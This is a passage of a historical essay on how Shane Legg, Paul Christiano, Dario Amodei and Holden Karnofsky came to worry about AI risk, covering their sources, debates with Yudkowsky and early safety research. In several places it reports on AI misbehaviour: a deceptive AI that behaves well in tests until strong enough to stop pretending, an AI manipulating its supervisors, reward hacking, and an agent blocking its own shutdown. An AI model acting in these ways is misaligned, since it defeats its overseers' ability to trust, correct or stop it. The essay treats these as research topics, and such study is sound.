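Many groups would then be building AGI modeled on the brain, and those with promising results would get access to supercomputers about a thousand times faster than a desktop. But there would still be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI that is reliably good for humanity.

This is probably the best evidence of priming in Legg's case. He got the date from hardware and neuroscience, but it was alarming because progress on Friendly AI, a project Yudkowsky had conceived and named, was slow by comparison. Kurzweil looked at much the same curves and was optimistic. If Legg had never heard of Friendly AI, he might still have worried in the general way that AIXI and Good suggest, but he could hardly have described the danger as a race between AGI and Friendly AI theory.

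### A quarrel over method, and the money for DeepMind

Legg agreed with the Institute about the problem but thought its plan was bad. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes a 2009 blog post in which he gave his impression that the Institute considered AGI so dangerous to build that only one coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct design, could make it safe. He compared this to betting on a single, highly constrained horse. He preferred something like a venture capital company for AGI that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no headway, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the effort would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

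Legg explained the disagreement further when he answered LessWrong's questions in 2011. Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building it, he said this was a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody yet knew how a human-level AI would work. He expected the people who built such a system to scale it up well beyond human ability before it began to improve itself. He thought self-improvement might then go very fast, or might prove impossible because of diminishing returns. Yet he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

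Legg thought awareness of the risk was too low but was uneasy about raising it. He said that by the time mainstream researchers started to worry, companies or governments might be secretly panicking and starting an arms race.

Between the blog post and the interview, Legg, Hassabis and Suleyman had founded DeepMind, and the Institute's conference helped them fund it. Legg's thesis lists Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, among the speakers at the 2007 Singularity Summit, so Legg knew of his interest in the subject. About 600 people attended that meeting, according to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007). *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), a notice from the Institute, listed the 2010 Summit for 14 and 15 August in San Francisco. Legg and Hassabis both spoke there. Later accounts say that Yudkowsky introduced them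 to Thiel, whose venture capital firm became DeepMind's first major backer. Tallinn, whom the Institute had persuaded to worry about AI, was another early investor.

The Summit therefore helped launch a company that did much to advance large neural networks. But Legg was concerned about AI before the Summit, and had said so in his thesis two years earlier. DeepMind also followed his plan more than the Institute's, since its founders set out to build AGI first and work on its safety along the way.

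Legg learned about the trend and the danger from only partly the same sources. By his own account, he was defending the growth of supercomputers in 1990, and he took the brain estimate from Moravec and Kurzweil, neither of whom is known mainly for warning about AI. His sources on the danger were Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the theory of AIXI. But these people's social circles overlapped. Kurzweil spoke at the 2007 Summit alongside Thiel, and Goertzel, Legg's former employer, was arguing with Yudkowsky on the email list. A young researcher looking for serious discussion of human-level AI around 2001 would have found forecasts and warnings in nearly the same place, because almost nobody else was discussing the subject.

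The important gap in the record of Legg's history is between 1990 and 2003. He may have begun to worry about AI when he read Kurzweil, when he worked for Goertzel, or when he first came across Yudkowsky, but no document from those years shows which. He may also have worried earlier, for reasons he never wrote down.

### Christiano began with the argument

Christiano has no memory comparable to Legg's from 1990. He was a mathematics student when he started writing on LessWrong in 2010, two years after winning a silver medal for the United States at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2011 the Institute planned to look for researchers at the Olympiad, and he closely matched the kind of person it described. This fits a common cause, in which a certain kind of gifted student is drawn both to LessWrong and to hard problems in computing.

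In his early posts, he took the Institute's problem as given and applied his own methods to it. In December 2010 he proposed using cryptography to confine an AI that might be hostile. The AI would run in encrypted form, so that it could work on a problem without affecting anything outside, and the operators would decrypt only an answer they could check. A year later he argued that a physical approximation of AIXI would probably come to doubt that its decisions had any effect on the world, and would then behave erratically. Neither post concerned neural networks or measured progress in AI.

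Christiano also did technical work with the Institute. In 2013, the year it became MIRI, he, Yudkowsky and two others wrote a paper on Alfred Tarski's proof that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic cannot define its own truth. They showed that a system can avoid this limit almost completely if it assigns probabilities to statements instead of classing them as true or false. MIRI wanted such results because it hoped to understand, before anyone built an AI, how one could reason reliably about itself. Christiano had therefore contributed to Yudkowsky's line of research, as well as reading his work, before he raised his later objections.

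Christiano kept two blogs in these years, *Ordinary Ideas* and *Rational Altruist*. In 2012 he suggested on *Ordinary Ideas* that an AI's goal could be defined as whatever a person would conclude after thinking for an extremely long time in ideal conditions. The idea clearly descends from Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which Burden summarises as having AI carry out humanity's well-informed will wherever people broadly agree. Christiano replaced humanity with one person in an imagined setting that he tried to specify mathematically. His proposal was still a scheme for directing a hypothetical superintelligence, and it would have been much the same without AlexNet's contest win that autumn.

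Christiano also became a recruiter, co-founding the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, a camp for mathematically gifted high school students. The Institute had hoped to run a programme for similar students.

### From imagined superintelligence to existing methods

Meanwhile Christiano was studying for a doctorate at Berkeley in learning theory, the mathematical study of how well programs can learn from data. While still a student, he spoke to Open Philanthropy, which he later advised. According to Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), he was highly uncertain whether speeding up AI would be good or bad overall, because faster progress might leave society less prepared but advanced AI could help with other threats to humanity's survival. He believed that a funder worried about safety would probably reduce the risk by entering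 the field, even if some of its grants sped up AI, because it might make other researchers more careful. He also favoured bringing more talented people into AI. These views were very different from the one Legg had attributed to the Institute in 2009, that only a single coordinated project could be safe.

By November 2016 Christiano had changed the object of his research. In an essay on what he called "prosaic" AI, he argued that people might build AGI without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. A large neural network might reproduce the quick judgements people make without conscious thought. Adding memory and attention, and training the whole with some variant of reinforcement learning, might then be enough for human-level ability. He did not say this was certain, or even likely. His case for studying it rested on other grounds:

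- Nobody knew how to align such a system, and building it would not necessarily teach anyone how.
- Researchers could start at once, because they already knew roughly what it would look like.
- If alignment turned out to be impossible for such systems, it would be important to find that out early, while developers could still agree to hold back.

Christiano was already worried about AI when progress in neural networks redirected his concern. He had spent about six years on the danger of machines whose design nobody could describe, and neural networks gave him a candidate design. This is a fairly clear case of priming, because he asked how anyone would control a much larger network instead of asking what the networks could be used for, as an engineer impressed by them would have done.

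Other researchers made the same change. Burden finds that work on AI risk was largely theoretical before 2014 and became increasingly empirical afterwards, partly because deep learning gave researchers a better idea of what advanced AI could look like. Christiano may have shifted partly because the field now had something to experiment on.

He finished his doctorate in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models. That June, he, Legg, Amodei and three colleagues published a method for training an agent on human preferences. A person watched pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and the agent learned to behave in ways the network scored highly. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time, a simulated robot had learned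 to do backflips. The method addressed the problem with the boat-racing agent by letting people convey what they wanted without writing a scoring rule.

The paper also brought together two of the earliest critics of the Institute's method, Legg and Christiano. In 2009 Legg wanted to develop general ideas about safety in the background, then concentrate on a particular design once a team made serious progress with it. Christiano had also come to prefer working on a design that people might actually build, though by a different route.

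### Where Christiano parted from Yudkowsky

Christiano and Yudkowsky's longest-running disagreement is about "takeoff", the transition from AI that makes a real difference to the economy to AI that far exceeds human ability. In 2021 Christiano told the podcaster Daniel Filan that there would probably be one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that the gap was only about a month.

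Christiano based his estimate on the cost of getting a given result from an AI system, which halves roughly every year as hardware and software improve. That hardly matters while AI does only a little of the world's work. But if AI systems were already getting as much done as all human workers together, and costs kept halving, the same money would buy twice that output after a year and four times after two. He allowed that bottlenecks would slow this somewhat, but doubted there were enough to stretch the process over decades.

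Christiano's "slow takeoff" is fast by ordinary standards. In a 2018 essay he defined it as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, many times the usual rate. He told Filan that his view was unusual in the world at large but not among effective altruists or people who work on AI safety, though he expected a longer transition than most of them did.

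Christiano could have found arguments for this dissent in the same place as the argument for danger. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated the speed of takeoff on Overcoming Bias in 2008, and MIRI later republished the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected that a single AI could improve itself fast enough to outrun the rest of the world, while Hanson expected progress to be spread across many systems and firms. Christiano ended up closer to Hanson on the pace of change and closer to Yudkowsky on the danger. Because the risk writers argued with one another in public, people could read them without absorbing a single doctrine.

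The disagreement about speed matters because speed affects how much researchers can learn from experiments on present systems. If AI takes years to go from useful to overwhelming, they will see weaker versions of the dangerous behaviour and can practise on them, but if it takes a month, the dangerous system may be quite unlike anything they have tested. Yudkowsky also argues that, whatever the speed, a system able to deceive its makers could behave well in every test until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Success with weaker systems may therefore be no guide, and humanity would get only one attempt. Christiano replied in 2022 that this conflates two claims. He accepted that people might not survive a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI, but argued that this doesn't mean they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

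That seems logically right, but it leaves open how much researchers can learn from the earlier experiments. The backflip method worked because a person could tell a good flip from a bad one. It is much less clear what happens when the system's work is too complicated for anyone to judge, and Christiano spent much of his later research on that problem.

They also pictured the catastrophe differently. Christiano told Filan that he imagined something like ten bad employees for every human being, doing almost all the work but wanting something else. By default, he expected people to understand less and less of what was going on, like a rich man whose orders somehow never lead to anything, rather than to face a sudden coup. He estimated that alignment failures would reduce humanity's potential by 10 to 20 percent on average, after accounting for the chance that things go well. In the same interview,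 he gave about a 50 percent chance that within 40 years AI would be taking over most jobs and speeding up most of what people do. That puts his midpoint around 2061, more than 30 years after Legg's. The two men were predicting slightly different milestones, but these are close enough to show that long acquaintance with the Institute did not give them a common timetable.

Christiano and Yudkowsky have argued for years, and the EA Forum's page on Christiano points to a separate list of their discussions. MIRI organised a series of debates in late 2021, and according to the closing log, by Shah and Yudkowsky, Christiano and Yudkowsky were to answer readers' questions together at the end. Neither had persuaded the other about takeoff by then.

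Christiano took from LessWrong the belief that aligning very capable machines was among the most important problems he could work on, and he still holds it. He formed his own views on how soon such machines would come, how fast they would improve and how to study them, and evidence from neural networks clearly influenced the last of these.

It is harder to say whether that evidence made him more worried or only changed what he did about the worry. He gave no public estimate of the risk in 2010 to compare with his 2021 estimate. There is also no record of what he thought about AI before he found LessWrong, so he might already have been worried and gone looking for people who agreed. His agreement with Yudkowsky that AI is dangerous is therefore weak as independent evidence. His disagreements are better evidence that he tested what he read, since he had strong social reasons to go along with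 it.

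## Dario Amodei: what he knew of AI risk before and during the Baidu work

A year before Amodei joined Baidu, he spent much of a day debating the argument for AI risk with Yudkowsky. At Baidu, he saw one of the early scaling trends in his own experiments, and he published his first paper on AI safety afterwards. If he had not met the argument before Baidu, he would be the best example of a researcher who came to worry about AI independently of earlier AI-risk writers.

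| Date | Event | Link to AI-risk ideas |
|---|---|---|
| About 2005 | Reads Kurzweil and some Yudkowsky | Exposure, by his later recollection |
| June 2010 | Writes a guest post for GiveWell | None in the text |
| May 2011 | Joins the call with Karnofsky and Tallinn | Exposure |
| December 2012 | Discusses problems in science with Karnofsky, Christiano and others | Contact |
| October 2013 | Debates Friendly AI with Yudkowsky | Exposure |
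| November 2014 | Joins Baidu | None known |
| Early 2015 | Reads drafts of Sam Altman's posts on machine intelligence | Exposure |
| June 2016 | Publishes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while at Google | His own work on the subject |
| July 2016 | Joins OpenAI | Works mainly on safety |

### A reader of Yudkowsky who gave to vaccines

Amodei told Patel in 2023 that by about 2005 he had read Kurzweil and some of what Yudkowsky had posted on the early internet. He thought the AI they described was far off, because nothing at the time came close to it. LessWrong and Overcoming Bias did not exist yet, so he must have read Yudkowsky's earlier essays. He was recalling this some eighteen years later, but by the 2011 call he could already discuss "friendly AI", which supports his account.

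The reading seems to have had little effect on what he did next. His father died in 2006 after a long illness, and Amodei moved his graduate work at Princeton from theoretical physics to biology. Big Technology reports that within four years of his father's death, a breakthrough let doctors cure 95 percent of cases of the illness, which had previously killed half its patients. Amodei also began giving money to charities in the developing world in 2006.

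In June 2010 Amodei explained to GiveWell's readers, in *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, how he had chosen where to donate $10,000. He had found GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog, and he discussed the decision with its staff. He hesitated between VillageReach, which improves the delivery of vaccines to clinics, and Stop TB, which helps governments treat tuberculosis. Stop TB looked better on paper. He estimated that it did two to three times as much good per dollar, because it mostly saved adults and he thought an adult's death was worse than an infant's. But he gave all the money to VillageReach. He argued that complex projects go wrong by default, and he could check each step of VillageReach's work, from whether the vaccines arrived and stayed cold to whether they reached the children. Stop TB worked through many governments, and he distrusted a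 process he could not examine in detail.

The post does not mention AI or any other threat to humanity's survival. It shows that Amodei knew Karnofsky and Hassenfeld and thought about charity much as they did. This connected him only loosely to AI-risk ideas, since GiveWell was not promoting them in 2010. He was also close to the beginnings of effective altruism. The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the charitable society Giving What We Can, commented on the post. According to the EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the society's pledge to give.

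The post is more useful as evidence of his judgement. He chose a plan he could inspect over one that promised more, and he later applied the same standard to AI safety research. That preference probably didn't come from the risk writers or from work on neural networks.

Amodei was a researcher at Stanford's medical school when he met with eight other people on 2 December 2012, the winter after AlexNet's victory, to discuss what was wrong with science. The group included Karnofsky, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in AI at Stanford. The month before, at a Singularity Institute workshop, Christiano had worked out the idea behind his paper on truth and probability. AI risk would have been a natural topic for this group.

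GiveWell's *December 2, 2012 meeting about meta-research* (2012) does not mention AI risk. The notes cover the market for laboratory equipment, how changing fields can hurt a career, small samples in psychology and the neglect of research on ageing. On machine learning, the group discussed shared code and researchers who, knowingly or not, tune their programs to the public test data. They also wanted larger datasets and the computing infrastructure to process them. That was perceptive for 2012, but the notes do not record who suggested it or mention neural networks. The group found general progress in machine learning hard to gauge because researchers designed their algorithms for particular kinds of data, a view that someone who already believed in scaling trends would be unlikely to express.

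So the 2010 post and the 2012 notes together prove that Amodei moved in Karnofsky's circle, and nothing about his views on AI.

### The debate with Yudkowsky in October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Amodei, Steinhardt and Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, to argue about MIRI's plans. MIRI edited and paraphrased the 62-page transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), so it does not always give the speakers' exact words. But all five participants approved the summary that MIRI (2014) published with it.

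Amodei had discussed the subject before this conversation. Karnofsky began by saying that he often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about what they saw as MIRI's bad strategy. Amodei had reread Karnofsky's posts beforehand. He also used Yudkowsky's phrase "value is fragile" without needing an explanation, whereas Karnofsky later had to ask what it meant. The phrase means that a future missing even a small part of what people value could lose nearly all its worth. Muehlhauser mentioned a reading group he was starting on a nearly complete draft of *Superintelligence*, so Amodei knew about the book at least eight months before it came out.

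Yudkowsky asked the others to imagine an AI whose programmers have watched it make people happy 10,000 times. Its actual goal is to produce smiles, and for now it can only do that by making people happy. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything with artificial smiling faces. Amodei found this AI very strange, because it would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile, and it seemed odd to him that anyone would give it such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between a smile and happiness perfectly well, but the programmers would have misunderstood its goal, because they had seen only its behaviour.

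His underlying point was that an AI with a false belief makes bad predictions and can correct itself, but it can't learn from observation that it has the wrong goal. Amodei suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might fail first for some other reason, such as having learned false assumptions in a virtual world, so safety might be somewhat correlated with working at all. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but pointed out that a working AI can still be unsafe.

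Before he had worked on a neural network at Baidu, Amodei agreed that a paperclip maximiser could exist, which is essentially Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He even agreed that most possible AIs might in some mathematical sense be paperclip maximisers, and he expected the whole field to agree if someone put it to them that way. But he doubted that people would build such a system. MIRI's summary lists him and Steinhardt as finding the smiling-faces kind of failure implausible.

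They also disagreed about what an AI would learn about people. Amodei thought that an AI dealing with people over a long period might have to understand the difference between a fulfilled life and a drug addict's pleasure. If so, it would acquire something like the idea of human welfare just by learning to predict people. Yudkowsky saw no reason for a paperclip maximiser to make that distinction. He thought it would need to know what people can be made to agree to, and that tricking them would work as well as benefiting them.

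Amodei proposed that an AI explain the steps of its plan to people and keep learning what they valued from their reactions. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete version so that he could "point out how it will kill you instead". He expected almost any goal to give a powerful system a reason to manipulate its supervisors. Amodei suggested limiting the rounds of feedback or how much the machine could remember, and admitted he might not have thought of the right methods. He thought the disagreement depended mainly on transparency, or how easily people could read an AI's plans from its internal state. He and Steinhardt thought transparency should not be too hard to achieve in a system that only answered questions.

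When Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks had lost out, Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Amodei, who had said a little earlier that Steinhardt knew the field better than he did, took no part in this exchange. He can't have learned his faith in large neural networks from Yudkowsky, who was still underestimating them a year after AlexNet. But Amodei had already suggested that Google might, within 10 or 20 years, build a visual system as good as the human one using statistical methods that nobody could see inside. He asked whether that opacity alone would make the system unsafe to use in a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was broadly content with such a component at the level of power available then, but much less so if someone ran it on a computer the size of the moon.

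Near the end they argued over how to interest other scientists. Amodei thought it would be enough to explain the problem and why it mattered in plain English, because researchers were clever and could do the rest. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to solve at least half of each problem itself before anyone else would take it up.

This evidence shows beyond reasonable doubt that Amodei had encountered arguments about AI risk, but it is harder to say how much they worried him. He spoke of world-ending AI as a real possibility, and he probably would not have spent a Sunday on MIRI's strategy if he thought the subject was nonsense. But he did not change his work because of it. GiveWell's notes of a January 2014 meeting on science policy list him as its scientific adviser (GiveWell 2014). When he left biology later that year, he joined a company to make AI more capable.

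### Baidu, and the drafts of Altman's posts

Amodei has given two compatible reasons for leaving biology, neither of them about safety. At Stanford he had studied proteins in and around tumours, and he told Big Technology that the complexity of the problems "felt like it was beyond human scale". Understanding it all would take hundreds or thousands of researchers working together, and AI seemed the only technology that might do that work in their place. He also told the careers adviser Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had always wanted to know how intelligence works. He had come to think that building parts of it would teach him more than studying the messy brain.

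Amodei considered founding a company, then leaned towards Google, but joined Baidu in November 2014 after Andrew Ng, who had a $100 million budget for AI research there, contacted him. Ng was a well-known sceptic about AI risk who compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, so Amodei is unlikely to have got his concern about AI risk from Ng.

His task was to build the best speech recognition system he could. He described his experiments to Patel as fiddling with dials. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer, gave it new data and repeated the old data less often. He called the discovery beginner's luck, since a postdoctoral researcher who needed a clever new idea to advance his career would not have spent his time this way. He began to think the pattern extended beyond speech only after he met Sutskever, shortly before the founding of OpenAI.

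While Amodei was at Baidu, he was also reading about the risk of human extinction. In early 2015 Sam Altman, who would co-found OpenAI that December, published two blog posts on machine intelligence, which *[Linkpost] Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces in full. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His argument was essentially Bostrom's instrumental convergence, and he recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. In the second post he called for government regulation and heavy spending on safety research, because nobody yet knew how to build the protections he wanted.

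Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially Dario". Karnofsky and Muehlhauser were also on the list, so three of the five people at the 2013 meeting had read the drafts. Amodei had evidently become someone an entrepreneur would consult about AI risk. He was therefore passing these ideas on as well as receiving them, and was already doing so when, by his own account, he thought the smooth trends held only for speech.

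The acknowledgement doesn't show that Amodei agreed with what he read. Altman wrote that a good outcome was possible but not the default. Two years later, Amodei rejected much the same view held by MIRI.

### Google and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

As Baidu's laboratory fell apart, Amodei moved to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, where he stayed for ten months. He told Wiblin that he joined OpenAI in about July 2016, so he must have arrived at Google around September 2015. He probably first worked on AI safety during this period. Big Technology dates his interest in safety to the same period, but he must have been interested earlier, since he had debated Yudkowsky two years before.

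His earliest detailed account of his motives comes from August 2016. In an interview that appears in Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, Amodei traced his interest to three things he had seen:

- Speech recognisers could be almost as good as a person on clear recordings of unaccented Americans, yet did terribly on accents or background noise.
- Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas.
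- Reinforcement learning was beginning to put AI in control of physical equipment, including the power supply of Google's data centres.

He added that the systems were advancing quickly and that the stakes would rise as they became more powerful. He mentioned Bostrom and Yudkowsky only when he came to the literature. He said he had known their work "for a while" and had always found it thought-provoking, but as a researcher he wanted to stick to the kinds of systems people were already building.

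The account is believable, but it overstates how much Amodei learned from technical experience alone. Yudkowsky had told the 2013 meeting about an example he once invented for a chapter of Bostrom's, in which a bank's neural network rejects black applicants although the bank has barred the use of race. Yudkowsky said that something very similar had since happened, and Amodei replied that this didn't surprise him at all. So Amodei had already discussed, in a debate about AI risk, how an opaque network could cause racial harm that nobody intended. That may have primed him to see Google's error as a safety problem. But the error was notorious, and any researcher at Google might have drawn a similar lesson from it.

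Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned these concerns into a research programme. They defined an accident as harmful behaviour that arises because the designers gave a system the wrong objective, trained it carelessly or made some other mistake in building it. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot earns a reward only for moving a box across the room, so it knocks over a vase on the way.
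- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot cannot ask its owner about every object before throwing it away, so it has to judge from a few answers.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try out ways of mopping, but must not learn about electrical sockets by putting a wet mop in one.
- **Distributional shift:** the robot learned on factory floors to use harsh chemicals, which do damage in an office.

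The paper describes how hard the remedies are. To prevent side effects, for example, one might penalise a robot according to the distance between the room's present state and its state at the start. But the robot would then try to stop every other change too, including changes that people make. One could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still. That also fails in some cases, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more harm than one that keeps going.

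*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* keeps some distance from Bostrom. In the introduction, Amodei, Chris Olah and their co-authors cited the danger of a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective, but argued that accidents can be discussed without such extreme scenarios, which can lead to needlessly speculative debate. They placed the Future of Humanity Institute in the "Futurist Community", one of several groups outside machine learning with an interest in safety. Olah, Amodei's main co-author, made a similar argument in Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016). He described most earlier discussion as very hypothetical and speculative, and thought it essential to ground the concerns in real machine learning research.

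Yet Amodei and the risk writers shared much of their subject. He told Conn's interviewer, Seth Baum, that the scenarios Bostrom describes are what you get when an extremely powerful system has problems like the five in the paper, especially side effects and reward hacking. The machine that covers the world with smiling faces is an example of reward hacking, and Amodei had called that kind of failure implausible in 2013. The paper also calls the problem of an agent that blocks its own shutdown interesting in its own right. Yudkowsky had pressed that problem on Steinhardt at length at the 2013 meeting. Steinhardt and Christiano were now Amodei's co-authors, so half of the paper's six authors had attended GiveWell's meeting in December 2012.

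The five problems seem to have come from two sources. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature in machine learning, and Amodei had seen distributional shift himself in speech recognisers that were confidently wrong. Machine learning researchers had written much less about side effects and reward hacking, the two problems that most resemble the risk writers' warnings. Someone who knew only the speech laboratory could easily have proposed work on safe exploration and distributional shift, but would have been less likely to include side effects and reward hacking.

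The paper names three trends that make the problem of accidents more urgent: the promise of reinforcement learning, the move to more complex agents and environments, and the growing autonomy of AI systems. It does not list growth in the size of networks, although Amodei and his colleagues at Baidu had published their speech results only six months earlier. It even gives speech recognition as an example of a technology with relatively little potential to cause harm. If the smooth scaling trends were what frightened Amodei, this is where one would most expect him to mention them.

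The paper's cautious tone may have been partly tactical, since it won over people who disliked talk of superintelligence. Amodei told Baum that the response was extremely positive, even from Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly dismissed long-term risks. Etzioni called the authors "the right people asking the right questions". In 2013 Amodei had expected a clear explanation in plain English to persuade people, while Yudkowsky was pessimistic, and Amodei seems to have been right. After he joined OpenAI, several people told him that they wanted to work on these problems.

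### The risk as he saw it in 2017

By July 2017 Amodei and Christiano made up OpenAI's safety team, with a third researcher about to join. Wiblin asked Amodei about the danger of superhuman AI. Amodei said he preferred to talk about AGI, because nobody knew whether a machine that reached human level would go far beyond it. He saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity, as Bostrom feared, if it was powerful enough and its makers had handled safety badly enough. But he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the default outcome, or that avoiding it would require solving an incredibly hard mathematical problem.

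Amodei called catastrophe a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome bad enough to prepare for. He thought there was perhaps a more than 50 percent chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it drew near. Even then, he said, the precautions would not have been a mistake, just as a fire alarm is not a mistake when the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue. He also worried that an individual, organisation or state might deliberately misuse an AGI that was itself perfectly safe.

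This is much the same position he took against Yudkowsky in 2013, when he accepted that a catastrophe was logically possible but doubted that it was likely. Working on neural networks had not persuaded him to accept MIRI's estimate of the odds. It may have changed his mind about transparency, which was central to the earlier debate. In 2013 he had thought that reading the internal state of a question-answering AI should not be too hard. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk (2017), a blogger looking into the risk from superintelligence, reports that Amodei now described transparency as a difficult research area that would attract too little investment. This was closer to Yudkowsky's view, and Amodei had spent most of the intervening years training networks whose workings nobody could read.

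In the same conversation, Amodei made the clearest early link between scaling and risk. He said researchers had made far more progress on prediction and action than on giving machines complex goals. If AGI was a long way off, work on goals would have time to catch up. If AGI needed only extensions of existing methods "and a lot of scaling", the risk would be much higher. In this argument, scaling is a reason to expect AGI soon, but the reason it might go wrong is still the difficulty of specifying goals, which Amodei had debated with Yudkowsky before he joined Baidu.

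### Which explanations the sequence permits

Amodei knew the argument for AI risk and its advocates before he saw the scaling trends, and when he explained his worry in 2016, he talked about brittle systems and reinforcement learning rather than smooth scaling curves. The trends alone, then, probably don't account for his worry.

Amodei also differs from Tallinn, who found the Singularity Institute's case convincing before any of the deep learning results. Amodei read Yudkowsky early but thought AI was too far away to matter. In 2011 he doubted that friendly AI applied to anything that really happens, and in 2013 he still found the standard example implausible. Yudkowsky's writing gave him the idea of AI risk and perhaps a mild concern, but he kept working in biology.

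The explanation that needs both ingredients is the best one because it accounts for why each of his objections weakened when it did. Around 2005 he objected that AI was far away. By his later account, AlexNet and then the trends at Baidu and elsewhere removed that objection between 2012 and 2017. In 2013 he objected that the failures Yudkowsky described were unlikely, but by 2016 he had watched real systems fail in ways their makers had not foreseen. The second ingredient was therefore practical experience with neural networks, including both their steady improvement with size and their unexpected failures. The link to scaling is less secure than the link to these failures, since no document from his time at Baidu shows him connecting the trend with danger.

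Another possibility is that Amodei's wish to do good on a large scale led him separately to the risk writers and to neural networks. After his father's death he gave money to save lives as efficiently as he could, which led him to GiveWell and, through Karnofsky, to Tallinn and Yudkowsky. The death also turned him to biology, whose complexity made him look to AI for help. This explains well why he was at the October 2013 meeting, but it explains less well the content of a paper he and Steinhardt helped write less than three years later. The paper covered side effects, reward hacking and shutdown, all of which resemble problems Yudkowsky raised at the meeting.

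## GiveWell and Open Philanthropy: how influence ran between funders and researchers

Karnofsky took part in the 2011 call with Amodei and sat beside him in the 2013 debate with Yudkowsky. He later ran a main funder of AI safety, joined OpenAI's board and married Amodei's sister. These ties don't establish that he taught the researchers around him to worry, because he was himself a sceptic until about 2014, and people who worked in machine learning helped to change his mind.

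### Eight years from hearing the argument to accepting it

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, summarised a longer account of his thinking that Open Philanthropy shared with its readers. He first heard the case for AI risk in 2007 from a group that included Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. He found it fascinating and immediately accepted much of it. He thought extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and might transform society, and he saw no particular reason to expect it to share human values. But he remained unconvinced for about seven years.

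He held back mostly because he guessed that computer scientists had strong counterarguments to the Singularity Institute's ideas and weren't bothering to state them. He felt unqualified to judge the ideas himself, so he had looked for endorsements from people with relevant knowledge and found almost none. The Institute's staff also put him off, because they seemed to think they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of anyone else.

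In 2011 he began looking for the missing counterargument, and thought he had probably found it in his distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. His friends in technical fields often found the idea of tool AI intuitive, and none of the Institute's supporters could explain to his satisfaction why AI should be an agent. The distinction became a main part of the critique he published in 2012.

He began to lose confidence in the unseen experts after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no interest in the Institute's subject or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. If so, their silence was not evidence that they had an unstated refutation. His organisation began a brief investigation in January 2014, and by June he had published his guess that researchers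 were neglecting a problem on which early action might help.

*Superintelligence* shifted Karnofsky's views further. He had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He expected machine learning researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that aligning a machine's values with people's was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling. He also noticed that no AI researcher was using his distinction between tools and agents, which made him doubt that it mattered.

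By early 2015 he considered the risk real. He had also concluded that no academic field specialized in it, and he knew of nobody who had clearly given it more thought than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

Karnofsky gave some weight to technical progress. Besides changing his view of agents, deep learning persuaded him that people might not be able to see how an AI reached its decisions, though he had previously assumed they usually could. But he ranked this below what he had learned about the experts, so his change of mind is weak evidence about the danger. He had stopped believing in a counterargument he had never seen, and experts can fail to refute a claim because none of them has examined it.

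### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The last large push came from a conference in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Karnofsky's team had paused its own investigation for the conference. According to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), one Sunday session covered how and when people might create human-level AI, and Hassabis was among the speakers. Another covered whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, with talks by Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk and a panel that included Legg and Yudkowsky.

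The organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody share another person's remarks without permission, so it is much easier to establish who attended than who persuaded whom. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes biographies of about 75 participants. Sutskever, Christiano and Steinhardt are among them, but not Amodei, who had joined Baidu two months earlier, or Karnofsky.

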